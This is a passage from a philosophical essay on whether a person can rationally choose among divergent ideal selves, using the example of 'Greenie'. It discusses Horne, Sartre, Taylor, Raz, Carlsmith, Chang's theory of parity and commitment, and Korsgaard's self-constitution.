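If the actual self is too ignorant and confused to determine what is valuable for her, it seems strange to let her choose which ideal self determines it. Horne replies that idealization has already corrected these faults, because every candidate is fully informed and coherent. Idealization was never meant to leave only one candidate, and if several remain with equal claims, he sees no reason why Greenie's own preferences shouldn't decide between them. Similarly, a patient who knows no medicine can choose the surgeon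 she finds easiest to talk to from a list of qualified ones.

But the surgeons agree about what counts as a recovery, so the patient's ignorance is unlikely to do her much harm. Greenie's possible ideal selves disagree about whether to kill people. A subjectivist can say that she can't choose the wrong one, since no ideal self is better for her than another until she chooses. But then she can't choose the right one either, and according to the first premise of the general argument, a decision to which no standard applies isn't rational. Horne seems content to say that by this stage the choice is up to her.

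His solution still has an advantage over tossing a coin, because the choice reflects something about Greenie. He imagines her looking at the saboteur and realising, with a rush, that she has been looking for this all along. If she chooses this way, she isn't just applying a standard she already accepted, and she doesn't have to pick the candidate most like her present self. But the woman who longed to marry her high-school sweetheart may have felt the same rush.

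Much depends on how well Greenie understands the candidates. If she appreciates each life as the self who leads it does, she has to do what Rosati thought no single adviser could. If she sees them only from her present point of view, she may be attracted to a life she has misunderstood. Joe would be in a worse position. He could reject galaxy Joe for being strange, which would favour candidates like himself, or choose galaxy Joe without knowing what he was choosing.

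The candidates might explain themselves to Greenie, but a fully informed self would know exactly which words would persuade her. Carlsmith found it hard to tell insight from brainwashing, and Greenie would have to do it while several brilliant candidates competed for her support. If they aren't allowed to speak, she may never learn what they find valuable in their lives.

Greenie's choice may also vary with her mood. She might choose the saboteur the day after a forest fire and the climate scientist after lunch with her parents. The order in which she meets the candidates could matter too. If she met the saboteur first, the others might seem timid, but if she had just spent time with the conservationist, the saboteur might seem monstrous. If she always preferred the last of the three candidates she met, each would win in two of the six possible orders.

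This is a serious problem for Horne because he needs the actual self to respond determinately. He acknowledges that if the hypothetical choice were indeterminate too, the underdetermination problem would remain unsolved. He could specify that Greenie meets all the candidates at once, in whatever mood she is actually in. That might produce a single answer, but what is valuable for her could then depend on trivial influences on her mood, such as what she had for lunch.

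We could instead ask what Greenie would choose if she were calm, rested and attentive. But this idealizes the chooser, and several equally calm and attentive Greenies might make different choices. Or we could take the ideal self she would choose in most moods and most orders. This is another vote, with moods in place of ideal selves, and we have no better idea of how to count moods. If Greenie would choose the climate scientist in almost any mood and order, these difficulties hardly matter and Horne's solution works well. It works least well for people who are deeply torn, who need it most.

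### Choosing for oneself

Horne thinks trusteeship gives people ownership of their lives. He hopes an ideal self's wishes may seem less alien to a person who has chosen that self as her trustee. He admits that someone might find all her ideal selves remote and unappealing, but he expects this to be rare because each develops from values she already has. He also thinks a choice among disagreeable options is better than no choice.

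That may be true of choices people actually make. A woman who chooses one of two dull jobs at least has some say in what happens to her. But in Horne's theory, Greenie's reasons depend on what she *would* choose if she could survey all her ideal selves, which she can't. If someone worked out that she would choose the saboteur and told her so, she might find this as alien as the result of a vote, because she would have taken no part in the decision. It might even surprise her.

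To get the benefits of ownership, Greenie has to do some of the choosing herself, and Horne thinks people already do something like this. They choose role models. They turn down powerful jobs because they wouldn't like the people they would have to become to succeed in them. They buy books that promise to make them the best version of themselves, and they warn friends that a course of action might turn them into someone they won't like. Horne doesn't claim that anyone surveys a full range of ideal selves, and he leaves it to others to work out a practical method that would correct for our biases. But he thinks people who ask themselves what sort of person they want to be are doing a rough version of what he describes, and that this makes his account less abstract than it looks.

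These examples show that people think about whom to become as well as what to do, but most of them are easier than Greenie's case. Someone who refuses a job because it would make her ruthless already dislikes ruthlessness, so she has a standard to apply. Choosing a role model is closer to Greenie's case, because a young woman may admire a marine biologist before she can say what she admires. But the biologist is a real person, so the young woman can watch her for years and stop admiring her if the biologist turns out to neglect her children.

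## Choosing without a prior standard: radical choice and commitment

Horne's Greenie chooses a trustee by consulting what she already likes. Jean-Paul Sartre thought a person facing some choices has nothing to consult. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he describes a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's father was inclined to collaborate, and his elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. His mother lived for her one remaining son. The student could stay with her, or leave for England and join the Free French, knowing that his departure might drive her to despair.

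Sartre's student would certainly help one person, his mother, if he stayed with her. If he left to fight, he might help a whole nation, or he might get stuck in a Spanish camp or an office and help nobody. Sartre argues that no doctrine could settle the choice. Under Christian doctrine, he should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but his mother and his fellow fighters are both his neighbours, and it isn't clear which road is harder. Kant holds that he should never treat people merely as means, but he risks treating those who fight on his behalf that way if he stays, and his mother that way if he goes.

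The student thought he might follow his feelings, and stay if he loved his mother enough. Sartre replies that he could show he loved her enough to stay only by staying, so he couldn't first measure his love and then decide. Asking for advice wouldn't help either, because he would have to choose an adviser. Some priests supported the resistance and others collaborated, so when he picked one he would already have a good idea of what he would hear. Greenie has the same trouble with her ideal selves. Sartre told the student that he was free and had to choose, which meant inventing an answer.

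### Taylor's objection

Sartre's example supports a modest claim, that no doctrine ranks the student's two options for him. Sartre also held something much stronger, that nothing has value for a person until he chooses it. Charles Taylor attacked the stronger claim in *What Is Human Agency?*, and used the student to do so. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The student is in agony because his mother and his country both have a claim on him, and he recognises both claims before he has decided anything.
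2. If his choice created the claims, he could end his agony by declaring that one of them no longer counted. He could also work up an equally painful dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream.
3. He can do neither of these things, so his choice doesn't create the claims.
4. Perhaps he chooses only which claim comes first. If he does this by thinking about what sort of man it would be better to be, he relies on a view about what is better, and his choice isn't radical.
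5. If he thinks about nothing of the kind, he simply goes one way. He hasn't chosen a better life over a worse one.

Taylor adds that someone who set aside everything she valued to choose her values from scratch would have no point of view from which to choose. If Greenie did this, she couldn't even see the choice between the forests and the power-station workers as important, because she would have set aside whatever made them important to her.

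This objection seems right against the idea that all our values come from choice, but it is weaker against the modest claim. A man can recognise two claims on him that he didn't create, think hard about what sort of man to be, and still find that nothing he believes ranks one above the other. He has to act anyway, and Taylor's fifth step shows only that he can't afterwards describe what he did as choosing the better life.

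Taylor would reply that the student has given up too soon. On his realist reading, someone who deliberates about his deepest values is trying to find out what is worth being. He starts with a confused sense of what matters and tries to put it into words, which he can get wrong. The student may say he stays with his mother out of devotion when he stays out of fear, and a more honest description may change how he feels about staying. Taylor thinks the description partly shapes the feeling, so the student does more than report a fact about himself. He isn't inventing the feeling, though, because he can deceive himself about it. Since he can question any principle he uses to test the others, he has no fixed standard and can only re-examine his values as openly as he can.

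If Taylor is right, a standard can bind the student whether or not he accepts it, a possibility that the second premise of the general argument left out. A subjectivist will deny that such standards exist. But even a realist should allow that the student may look as carefully as anyone could, conclude that being a devoted son and being a brave soldier are both worthwhile, and still have to choose between them.

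### What reasons leave open

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish two ways of selecting something. A shopper who wants cereal and faces a row of identical boxes has no reason to take one over another, so she *picks*. If she takes muesli because she prefers it to cornflakes, she *chooses*. Picking is not irrational, since a shopper who refused to take any box until she found a reason to prefer it would get no cereal.

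Neither Sartre's student nor the shopper has a reason that settles the matter, but their positions differ. A coupon in one of the cereal boxes would give the shopper a good enough reason to take that one. The offer of a warmer coat for the journey to England would have slightly improved the student's prospects there, but he would have been just as torn.

Joseph Raz thinks that reasons usually make several options eligible without requiring any one of them. A woman who could teach or practise law may have good reasons for each, and no reason that defeats either. Neither choice would be a mistake, and her tastes and her will can settle which she makes. If rational people are normally in this position, Greenie doesn't need a tie-breaker between conservation and climate science. The fifth premise, which says that a choice without a standard is arbitrary, also looks less threatening, because Greenie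 can give a reason for what she does even though she can't show that it is better than the alternative.

Raz gives the example of someone who wants a pear and must choose between it and a banana, where he supposes that the merits of the two fruits can't be compared. He denies that wanting something is a reason to have it, so he leaves the person's desire out of the comparison, but he thinks it can still make choosing the pear rational. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang objects that if the person's desire bears on which fruit to choose, we should have counted it at the start, and then the pear may simply be better. If it doesn't, bringing it in later replaces the original choice with a different one.

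Raz has a reply, since Chang herself reads him as requiring only that a person have a reason for what she does and no conclusive reason against it. Taking the pear is then rational without the woman's wish, which only has to explain why she took it instead of the banana. This is enough for the choice of fruit, but it may not be enough for Greenie, who wants her decision to make some difference to how she should live afterwards. On Raz's view, as described so far, climate science is just as eligible the day after she decides to become a conservationist as it was the day before, apart from any trouble she has gone to in the meantime.

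### Passive and active ethics

Carlsmith came to believe that idealizing subjectivists had neglected this contribution by the chooser. Many of them treat an ideal self's verdict as a realist treats the truth, as something to discover and obey. He calls this approach *passive*. He illustrates the problem with a simple theory on which a person should do whatever she would do with full information. Suppose Greenie already has full information and asks what she should do. According to the theory, she should do whatever she would do with full information. But what she would do is try to do what she should, so she is back at her first question.

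She can get out of the circle by acting, since whatever she does will be right according to the theory, but she has to act before she can get any guidance from it. Carlsmith admits that other versions of subjectivism avoid the circle. If the theory relied on what she would *desire*, she could wait for the desires to arise. He still thinks the example is instructive, because it shows a person who always tries to match a standard and never creates one. In an *active* ethics, some choices create the standard. He concludes that subjectivism has to be more like existentialism, and less like a poor substitute for realism, than people often admit.

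Carlsmith thinks that what a person would feel under various conditions doesn't fix in advance who they are. This is why he could tell the friend who feared a Voldemort-like ideal self to reject it, even if every idealization procedure led there, because the friend could still make himself into someone else.

Carlsmith says that a choice of this kind is in a sense infallible, because there is nothing it has to match. Richard, a reader of his essay, objected that "infallible" is the wrong word, since it would be odd to call someone's taste in food infallible. Similarly, he thought, there may be a level at which it no longer makes sense to ask whether a person has got it right. He also asked why the choice shouldn't be arbitrary, since our starting desires and instincts are arbitrary and we have nothing else to work from. Gloor agreed with Carlsmith that we shouldn't expect ideal conditions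 to make the answers obvious. He expects that a person with unlimited time and information would still have to make difficult judgment calls, with no guarantee of making them properly.

Carlsmith conceded that "infallible" might mislead. But he thought these choices differ from tastes, because they feel as if they could go wrong. If he chose the happy puppies over galaxy Joe's patterns of light, he would hope he wasn't making a giant mistake. He also wanted an explanation of how choosing a career differs from the choice facing Buridan's ass, which stands between two identical bales of hay.

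His hope is difficult to reconcile with infallibility, because he has something to hope for only if he could make a mistake, and he could make a mistake only if a standard applies to the choice. He could have both hope and infallibility if the standard ruled out some options and left others open, and the person then added something of her own. Chang has developed a theory of this kind, and Carlsmith took the terms "passive" and "active" from her.

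Chang distinguishes a passive and an active view of what it is to be rational. On the passive view, which she thinks most philosophers hold without reflection (*Three Dogmas of Normativity*, 2022), the world gives us our reasons and our job is to discover them. For example, someone who meets a snake in the grass has a reason to stand perfectly still, which she needs to discover because she can't make it up. On the active view, people discover reasons like this one but can also create others.

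### Options on a par

A choice is hard, in Chang's sense, when one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in other respects, and neither seems at least as good overall. Chang argues that ignorance can't be the whole explanation of why such choices are hard. She describes someone who is choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie and cares only about which tastes better to her right now. The person is the authority on that question, yet she tastes both and finds neither better.

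They might be equally good, but she can test this. She adds whipped cream to the pie and likes it more than before. If the plain pie was exactly as good as the sorbet, the improved pie must be better than the sorbet. She tastes them again and still finds neither better. So the plain pie wasn't better than the sorbet, or worse, or equally good. If the cream makes too small a difference for her to judge reliably, she can add more cream and some cinnamon until the pie is definitely better than it was. The same argument applies to the student's warmer coat.

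Nobody has this sort of authority over which career would be best for her. Chang asks only for practical certainty here, meaning enough confidence to act on. A man on his way to work can be practically certain that he turned off the kitchen lights, and it would be silly to go back and check. If he wondered whether he had left his baby in a hot car, he would need to be much surer. Greenie has more at stake than the man with the lights, so she should spend a long time looking before she concludes that her reasons don't favour any of her options.

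Many philosophers infer from such examples that the options are incomparable. Chang disagrees, partly because if we couldn't compare two options, reason couldn't guide our choice between them, and we could only *plump* for one. She thinks this describes Sartre's student as Sartre understood him, a man deciding in a world that contains no reasons. But people decide between careers, or whether to have children, as rational agents weighing reasons. We can also clearly compare a thimbleful of sorbet with a large slice of pie, since the pie is better. It would be surprising if we could no longer compare them once the serving of sorbet was larger.

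Chang herself proposes that the options are *on a par*. The difference in value between them has some size but doesn't favour either one. She compares them to two student essays that both deserve a B. One is original but badly developed, and the other is solid and well written but only repeats the lectures. The essays are in the same neighbourhood of value, but they are too different in kind to be equally good. The table shows how Chang matches these relations to ways of responding.

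| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one? | Is the difference greater than zero? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | No | No | Pick either |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | There is no difference to assess | Plump, which is not an exercise of reason |

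Being on a par is different from being tied. Pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. If the sorbet were tied with both pies, the two pies would be equally good.

Other philosophers, including John Broome, explain hard choices by indeterminacy, meaning that there is no definite fact about which option is better. Chang replies that it would then be rational to settle hard choices arbitrarily, and they wouldn't be as hard as they are. This reply isn't decisive, because a woman might accept that it was indeterminate whether having a child would be better and still find it very hard to settle the question arbitrarily when so much depends on it. The example of the desserts supports parity better than the felt difficulty of choosing does.

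### Making a reason by committing to it

Chang next asks what someone can do when her reasons are on a par, as they might be for a student deciding between philosophy and law. Philosophy offers her intellectual excitement, and law offers financial security. These are *given* reasons, which come from the value of the options or from the student's desires. Once she has weighed them all, she can still put her will behind the excitement of philosophy. The excitement was already a reason because it is valuable, and her commitment makes it a *will-based* reason too. She may now have most reason to become a philosopher, while a student otherwise just like her who commits to financial security may have most reason to become a lawyer.

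Chang calls this view hybrid voluntarism because only some reasons come from the will, whereas Kantian theories of self-legislation trace all reasons to the will. Chang (2013) points out in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* that Kantians also look for what any rational will *must* will. The commitments she describes are optional, and two fully rational people can make different ones.

Most of Chang's examples of commitment come from love. If you chat every morning with Harry, who makes your coffee, you have some reason to tip him well, but no special reason to give him a kidney. If you are committed to Harry as a partner, you do have such a reason. She argues that this commitment isn't a promise, because a promise requires someone else to take it up, and a person can commit herself alone in her living room. In Hollywood romances, the carefree bachelor has to resolve privately that the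 heroine is the one for him, and his wedding vows would seem empty if he hadn't. The commitment isn't a belief that Harry is wonderful either, because anyone with the same evidence about him could share that belief without being committed to him.

To explain how willing something could make it a reason, Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, compares it to giving a word a meaning. She makes up the word "vallume" and stipulates that it means beautiful, hidden light. The word then has that meaning because she said so, and she makes a mistake if she uses it to mean something else. Similarly, someone who commits to a consideration makes it a reason, and we can criticise her if she then neglects it. Promising to wash a car, by contrast, may only trigger an existing principle, just as punching someone in the nose triggers a principle that gives the puncher a reason to make amends.

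The comparison makes the idea less mysterious. Nobody disputes that people can decide what their own words mean, because a word has no meaning until someone gives it one. But Chang needs reasons to work the same way, and that is much less obvious. A sceptic could say that the philosophy student has only formed a strong intention and now feels differently about her options. Chang replies that anyone who wills something to be a reason presupposes that she can succeed, just as someone who stipulates a meaning does. But people can presuppose a power they don't have, as a man does when he tries to bend a spoon by thinking about it.

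Chang says that no reason guides the act of will by which the student commits to excitement and not to security, and that it is "just something we do." This sounds like the arbitrary choice that Taylor found in Sartre. Hybrid voluntarism avoids the first half of Taylor's objection, because the student commits to something she already has good reason to value, and she can't invent a dilemma about ice cream. The second half still applies, because neither option is better, so she isn't choosing the better one when she commits. Chang would accept this but add that committing differs from picking a box of cereal. The student has given herself a new reason, and she stands behind it, while the shopper's reasons are the same after she has picked.

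A person whose reasons are on a par can *drift* instead of committing. She might go into law because it is the safest path or because her parents would like it, without putting herself behind either reason. Drifting is rational too, since she isn't acting against her reasons. Chang remarks that law schools are full of people who drifted there.

### Changed by the choosing

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) describes two ways a choice can change who someone is. In an *event-based* transformative choice, a result of the choice changes the person. Mike May regained part of his sight after 43 years of blindness. Before the operation, he was a record-breaking skier who got around extremely well, and afterwards he struggled to recognise a can of Coke in a shop. Being able to see, and all that followed from it, changed him, and would have done so even if someone else had made the decision.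 L. A. Paul and Ullmann-Margalit describe life-changing decisions this way.

In a *choice-based* transformative choice, the act of choosing changes the person who chooses. Chang's example is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her rich life to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. If she commits herself to this work on Monday, she has different reasons that same day, before the work begins. For the choice to have this effect, she must choose in what Chang calls the thick sense, by putting herself behind the option. If she chooses in the thin sense, she merely selects the option and intends to go. She might still come back a different person, but the war would have changed her, and her choice would only have led her there.

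The example of Sophie fits less well. In William Styron's novel, a Nazi forces her to decide which of her two children will live, and Chang says that her choice turns her into a tragic figure, haunted by her part in her daughter's death. But Sophie surely doesn't put herself behind any feature of what she does, and the choice haunts her only afterwards. This looks more like a terrible event brought about by a choice. The surgeon is a better example because we can say exactly what her choice changed.

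Commitment changes what Chang calls a person's *normative character*, her will-based reasons, which Chang distinguishes from who the person is deep down. An overworked woman who moves to the countryside and learns to sit on the porch at sunset may keep all her old principles, but she now has different reasons for how she spends an evening. In *Hard Choices*, Chang applies the idea even to haircuts. Someone who commits to the ease of short hair has, in a small way, made herself a different rational agent from someone who took whatever the hairdresser offered.

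So people make themselves who they are often and in small steps, which seems more realistic than doing it in a single choice made without any prior standard. But this also means that a person can constitute herself, in Chang's sense, without ever facing the question that troubles Greenie. The woman on the porch, for example, has changed her reasons but may never have doubted what makes a life good.

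### Reasons at will

Hybrid voluntarism holds that people can create reasons by willing them, but that given reasons take priority. Chang says given reasons have "first dibs" on what a person should do. This priority answers the worry that people could justify anything by willing reasons for it. Chang considers a parent who commits to satisfying her child's every desire. She would then have reasons to buy the child a mountain of toys, even if they were bad for the child. But if her given reasons count against buying the toys, she shouldn't buy them, whatever she wills. Her will can decide the matter only when her given reasons don't settle it, for example because the options are on a par.

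In her 2020 paper, Chang broadens the conditions for commitment. A person can now create a reason by committing herself whenever the reasons at stake are incommensurable, meaning that no scale of units measures them all. If she can save either five lives or one, and only the number of lives matters, the first option is better by exactly four lives, and she cannot create a reason by committing herself. If moral goodness is what matters, there are no such units, and she can commit herself even though the reasons on one side are stronger. Since few of the things we care about can be measured in units, Chang says that we can commit ourselves nearly all the time.

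This makes the priority of given reasons more important. If a will-based reason could outweigh a stronger given reason wherever there were no units for comparing them, the indulgent parent could again excuse her indulgence, because no scale measures a child's delight against her character. If it couldn't, no number of reasons the parent added would change what she should do. The second reading avoids this problem, and it lets will-based reasons settle the choice only in the cases that the earlier papers describe.

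The protection this gives Greenie depends on where her given reasons come from. If the workers' lives give her a reason not to kill them, regardless of what she wants, sabotage isn't on a par with conservation, and she can't make it right by committing to it. Chang counts both value-based and desire-based reasons as given. A subjectivist accepts only desire-based reasons, and thinks Greenie's reasons depend on what she would desire after idealization. Her two ideal selves, the conservationist and the saboteur, desire different things. If nothing ranks one above the other, nothing prevents Greenie from committing to sabotage.

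A further difficulty is that options must be on a par *with respect to* something. Chang holds that nothing is better than anything else without qualification, only better, for example, as a dessert, as a career, or with respect to justice. Greenie's careers may be on a par with respect to how well her life would go. But then she has already accepted her own well-being as a standard and is using her will to decide a question it leaves open. If she doubts whether her well-being is the right standard, she needs some other respect in which to compare it with, say, the survival of the forests. She can keep asking whether each new standard is the right one, and each answer will give her another that she hasn't created by committing to it.

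According to the fifth premise, choosing an ideal without a standard is arbitrary. Chang shows how a choice could be rational when there is a standard but it doesn't select a single option. Her account probably covers most occasions when people wonder what to make of their lives. Taylor's argument would still apply to a person who had no standard at all.

### Commitments that can be taken back

Even a well-founded commitment would be of little use to Greenie if it didn't bind her. Chang says that a person can undo a commitment "even in the next moment" if she can no longer stand behind it, as people do when they get cold feet about a marriage. In this respect, a commitment is weaker than what decision theorists call a resolute choice, where someone adopts a plan that binds her later. Greenie could commit to conservation on Monday and to climate science on Tuesday, and have most reason to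 do a different thing each day.

Chang points out that giving up a commitment can still have bad consequences. Someone who commits to George may marry him, and if they divorce, she may owe him alimony whether or not she still cares about him. Horne said something similar about the training and colleagues that Greenie acquires when she follows the marine biologist. But these consequences come from what people do after committing themselves, so they don't show that the commitment binds the person who made it. A person who drifted into marrying George would owe him just as much.

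A better answer is that a commitment binds a person for as long as she has it, just as the meaning of "vallume" constrains the word's inventor until she changes it. If Greenie spends every weekend in bed while still committed to the forests, she is failing by a standard that applies to her, but she isn't if she has stopped caring about them. Chang mentions a related distinction that Connie Rosati draws for promises people make to themselves. A man who has promised himself to give up smoking lets himself down if he breaks the promise, but not if he changes his mind about holding himself to it.

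A smoker with a cigarette in his hand will be tempted to say that he has changed his mind. If saying so were enough, he could never break his promise, and Greenie could never fail to live up to a commitment. But Chang thinks people don't always know what they are committed to. She describes a man who sees himself as a carefree bachelor but would give his life for the woman he has lived with for decades. He is committed to her even if he denies it. Greenie could be wrong in the same way when she announces, one tired Saturday, that she has finished with the forests, and her friends might realize it before she does.

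This makes commitments harder to escape, but it also makes them look less like acts of will. Chang allows that someone can decide to commit himself without being aware of it, as his plans gradually come to include another person and her interests come to matter more to him. He can even be committed without having decided at all. From the outside, both look much like drifting. She insists that a lawyer who is committed to the law differs from one who just ended up in it, even if neither ever made a decision, and most of us would recognise the difference. But the more a commitment depends on what a person would sacrifice and how she has come to live, the less she can make or undo it in a moment.

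## Korsgaard's self-constitution: standards built into agency

Chang's power to create reasons operates within a standard that a person already accepts, so it can't help someone who doubts all her standards. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, thinks some standards apply to Greenie just because she acts, whether or not she accepts them. In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard (2009) argues that people make themselves into agents by acting, and that they can do this only by following certain principles. On her view, the standards come from what acting requires, not from values that exist in the world for us to find.

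### From reflection to agency

A giraffe that smells a lion runs, and instinct settles the matter. A person who smells smoke can notice that she wants to run and ask whether she should. Korsgaard's argument starts from this capacity to stand back from an impulse, and has roughly four steps:

1. Once Greenie has asked whether to cut a pipeline, the strength of her urge to do it doesn't answer her question. She needs a reason.
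2. To treat something as a reason is to endorse a principle that covers other cases. If Greenie cuts the pipeline because it is polluting a river, she accepts that such pollution counts in favour of sabotage elsewhere.
3. Acting on the principle makes the movement her own. If the urge alone had moved her hand, something in her would have cut the pipeline, but she wouldn't have.
4. In choosing her principle, Greenie therefore makes herself the author of what she does. Korsgaard calls this *self-constitution*, and a person can do it well or badly.

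Step 2 is the hardest to accept. Greenie might think she can cut this pipeline today for a reason that implies nothing about any other pipeline or any other day. Korsgaard calls this *particularistic willing* and argues that it is impossible. Nothing would distinguish someone who willed this way from the impulse she was acting on, and over time she would be only "a mere heap" of impulses. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, recalls Korsgaard's example of Jeremy, an aimless student who is always halfway through one thing when something else catches his attention. Korsgaard concludes that if willing can't be particular, it must be universal. Pauer-Studer explains in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (2017) that this is how Korsgaard arrives at Kant's categorical imperative.

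This is more plausible if we don't require too much of a principle. Greenie can make an exception when she meets a case she hadn't foreseen, if something about the case explains the exception. Even a person who always follows the desire of the moment has a kind of principle, since she treats whatever she now desires as a reason. But if that counts as a principle, step 2 excludes very few ways of living.

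Step 3 depends on a view about what distinguishes an action from something that merely happens in a person. *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 2008) contrasts two models of the soul. In Hume's model, reason and passion are separate forces struggling for control, while in the one Korsgaard finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, like the parts of a state. A country declares war when its parliament votes for it in the proper way, even if many citizens object, but not when a mob burns down an embassy. Similarly, Greenie acts only when the movement comes from her as a whole, through her constitution.

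### Houses and agents

Korsgaard calls the principles that make someone an agent *constitutive standards*. Her example is a house, whose purpose is to provide shelter. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but if the builder leaves out the roof and the walls, he hasn't built a house at all. We use the same standard to judge whether something is a house and how good a house it is. In *Constitutivism and the virtues*, Korsgaard (2019) writes that a thing must meet the standard to some extent to be that kind of thing, which she calls the "constitution requirement".

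Unlike a house, which a builder makes, an agent makes herself into an agent, and into the particular agent she is, by conforming to the standards. Korsgaard thinks that Aristotle's virtues may meet the constitution requirement but not this further requirement of self-constitution, and that he therefore can't explain why people are responsible for what they are.

Korsgaard thinks agents have two such standards. The hypothetical imperative requires a person to take the necessary means to her ends. If Greenie wants to be a marine biologist but never applies for a course, she isn't making anything happen. The categorical imperative requires a person to act only on principles she could will as universal laws. By following it, she ensures that she, rather than some impulse, causes what happens. In Korsgaard's comparison with logic, as Pauer-Studer reports it, someone who rejected basic rules of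 inference outright would do more than reason badly, because her beliefs would no longer fit together well enough to be a mind.

Standards of this kind are easy to defend against a sceptic. A builder who asks why his house should keep out the rain doesn't understand what a house is. He can escape the standard by building something else, but Korsgaard thinks nobody can escape acting. Even if Greenie stays in bed to avoid the question, she has decided to stay there, and doing so is an action. So the standards of agency, unlike those of housebuilding, bind everyone unconditionally.

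If Korsgaard is right, the second premise of the general argument is false, because Greenie is subject to standards that she never chose and that come from neither the conservationist nor the saboteur. Whether these standards can settle who she should become depends on how much they require.

### From a particular identity to humanity

So far, the standards built into agency have little content. Korsgaard separates the categorical imperative, which requires only that a person act on some law, from the moral law, which requires laws that all rational beings could agree to act on together. Greenie could satisfy the categorical imperative by acting on a law about her own interests over her whole life, or about the interests of her family or her nation.

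How she thinks of herself determines the range of her law. A *practical identity* is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. Being a mother, a Muslim, a psychiatrist or somebody's friend can be a practical identity. A person's identities give her reasons, and what they forbid gives her obligations. For example, a psychiatrist must not betray her patients' secrets, and if tempted to, she may feel she couldn't live with herself afterwards.

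Most of these identities are contingent. In Korsgaard's example, a Capulet who falls in love with a Montague may decide that being a Capulet doesn't matter after all. From this contingency she argues for an identity that nobody can give up. Baiasu (2016), in *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*, quotes the central passage from her earlier work, and the argument runs like this:

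1. Greenie is a reflective animal, so she needs reasons in order to act.
2. Her reasons come from her practical identities, for example as a daughter or a conservationist.
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything.
4. Her reason for having some identity or other therefore doesn't come from any particular one. It comes from her being human, meaning a creature that needs reasons to act and live.
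5. Her humanity can give her this reason only if she values it.
6. So if Greenie has any reasons at all, she must value herself as a human being.

Someone could accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. The value of a vaccine depends on there being a disease, but nobody has to value the disease. Similarly, Greenie's need for reasons might explain why she values things without being valuable itself. Korsgaard has since changed this part of the argument. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she says that she doesn't need the general claim that a condition of all value must be valuable. To value people is to treat what they choose and care about as having value, so Greenie already values herself when she treats her own ends as worth pursuing. This avoids the vaccine objection, but it also makes valuing oneself a more modest achievement, since even a selfish person treats her own ends as worth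 pursuing.

Even if Greenie has to value her own humanity, she might not have to value anybody else's. Consistency requires her to admit that a power-station worker's humanity gives *him* reasons, just as hers gives her reasons, but that could leave them permanently at odds. Korsgaard concedes this, and appeals instead to Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand. She claims that reasons, like meanings, can't be private. If she is right, the worker can obligate Greenie because his reasons can enter her deliberation directly. But Greenie might understand his reasons and still give them no weight.

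Baiasu finds a general difficulty in such arguments, which the philosopher Eric Wiland compared to pulling rabbits out of hats. If the conclusion contains only what is already in the concept of an agent, it can't be stronger than the premises. If it goes further, something else has to connect it with agency. Baiasu thinks Korsgaard's argument needs more work here, and that the missing connection may commit her to a metaphysical position she wouldn't welcome.

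### How an agent can make herself

Self-constitution also seems impossible. Greenie can make herself only by acting, but she must already be an agent to act. Korsgaard calls this the paradox of self-constitution, and it resembles Galen Strawson's argument that nobody can create herself.

Korsgaard answers that a person continues to make herself as she acts. A giraffe keeps itself alive by eating leaves, digesting them and replacing its tissues, and it can do this because it is already alive. Being a giraffe is this continuing activity, so we don't need to find a first moment when a giraffe that didn't yet exist began producing itself. Agents likewise keep themselves going by acting, and each action draws on the agent they already are. Chappell adds that people acquire other rational abilities gradually. A child learns to read over some months, and there needn't be a particular minute when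 she first could.

This seems a good answer to the question of how self-constitution gets started, but some critics have found a related problem in how Korsgaard describes principles. Sometimes she puts the agent's identity first, as when Greenie asks whether someone with her identity could will a principle as a law. At other times she puts the principle's form first. In Plato's example, a man may refuse to return a borrowed weapon because its owner has gone mad and might hurt someone, but not because he wants it for himself. The act is the same in both cases, but on Korsgaard's reading, the principle of refusing in order to prevent harm is good because its act and purpose fit together. On this account, people become unified agents by acting on well-formed principles.

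Each account seems to depend on the other. If identity comes first, Greenie needs to be a well-formed agent before she can test a principle, but only acting on good principles could have made her one. If form comes first, she must be able to recognise a good principle without relying on who she is, but Korsgaard says that whether a principle can serve as a law depends on how a person conceives of her identity. The critics conclude that the laws people end up with are arbitrary.

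Korsgaard could reply that identity and principle develop together, as an animal's heart and lungs do. Neither organ has to exist first, since each helps keep the other working. That answers the objection that self-constitution could never begin. But many kinds of animal have organs that support one another. Similarly, Greenie could become either a conservationist or an investor whose principles fit her identity, so she couldn't use fit to decide which to prefer.

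### Laws that one can repeal

The same difficulty arises for self-legislation, which O'Shea called either redundant or arbitrary. He separates two questions, why people should give themselves laws at all and how they should decide which ones. Korsgaard answers the first by saying that reflective creatures can't act without principles, and can't regard a principle as their own if someone else imposes it on them. O'Shea thinks she has much less to say about the second. She shows that a person must treat some of her identities as sources of reasons, but not which ones. And because she criticises realists for ending reflection too early, she can't simply end it herself when someone asks which identity to have.

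Such laws may also fail to bind anyone. G. A. Cohen borrowed Hobbes's point that laws don't bind a sovereign who can repeal them. If Greenie's authority over herself comes from her own will, she can presumably release herself from her laws whenever she likes, as she could with Chang's commitments. If she can't, the laws don't seem to be of her own making.

Recent Kantians have tried to escape this dilemma by looking for something that belongs to the will but that nobody can change by choice. One proposal identifies autonomy with the basic dispositions that make a person able to act. These dispositions are Greenie's own, since without them there would be no Greenie to command. She also can't drop them and remain an agent. The norms that come with them are therefore neither foreign to her nor optional.

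This may well explain why she has to take the means to her ends. It explains much less about why she should be faithful to the forests, because the dispositions that make her an agent also make the investor an agent. The proposal describes only a minimal self, and Greenie needs help with the richer, more specific conceptions of who they are that people add to it.

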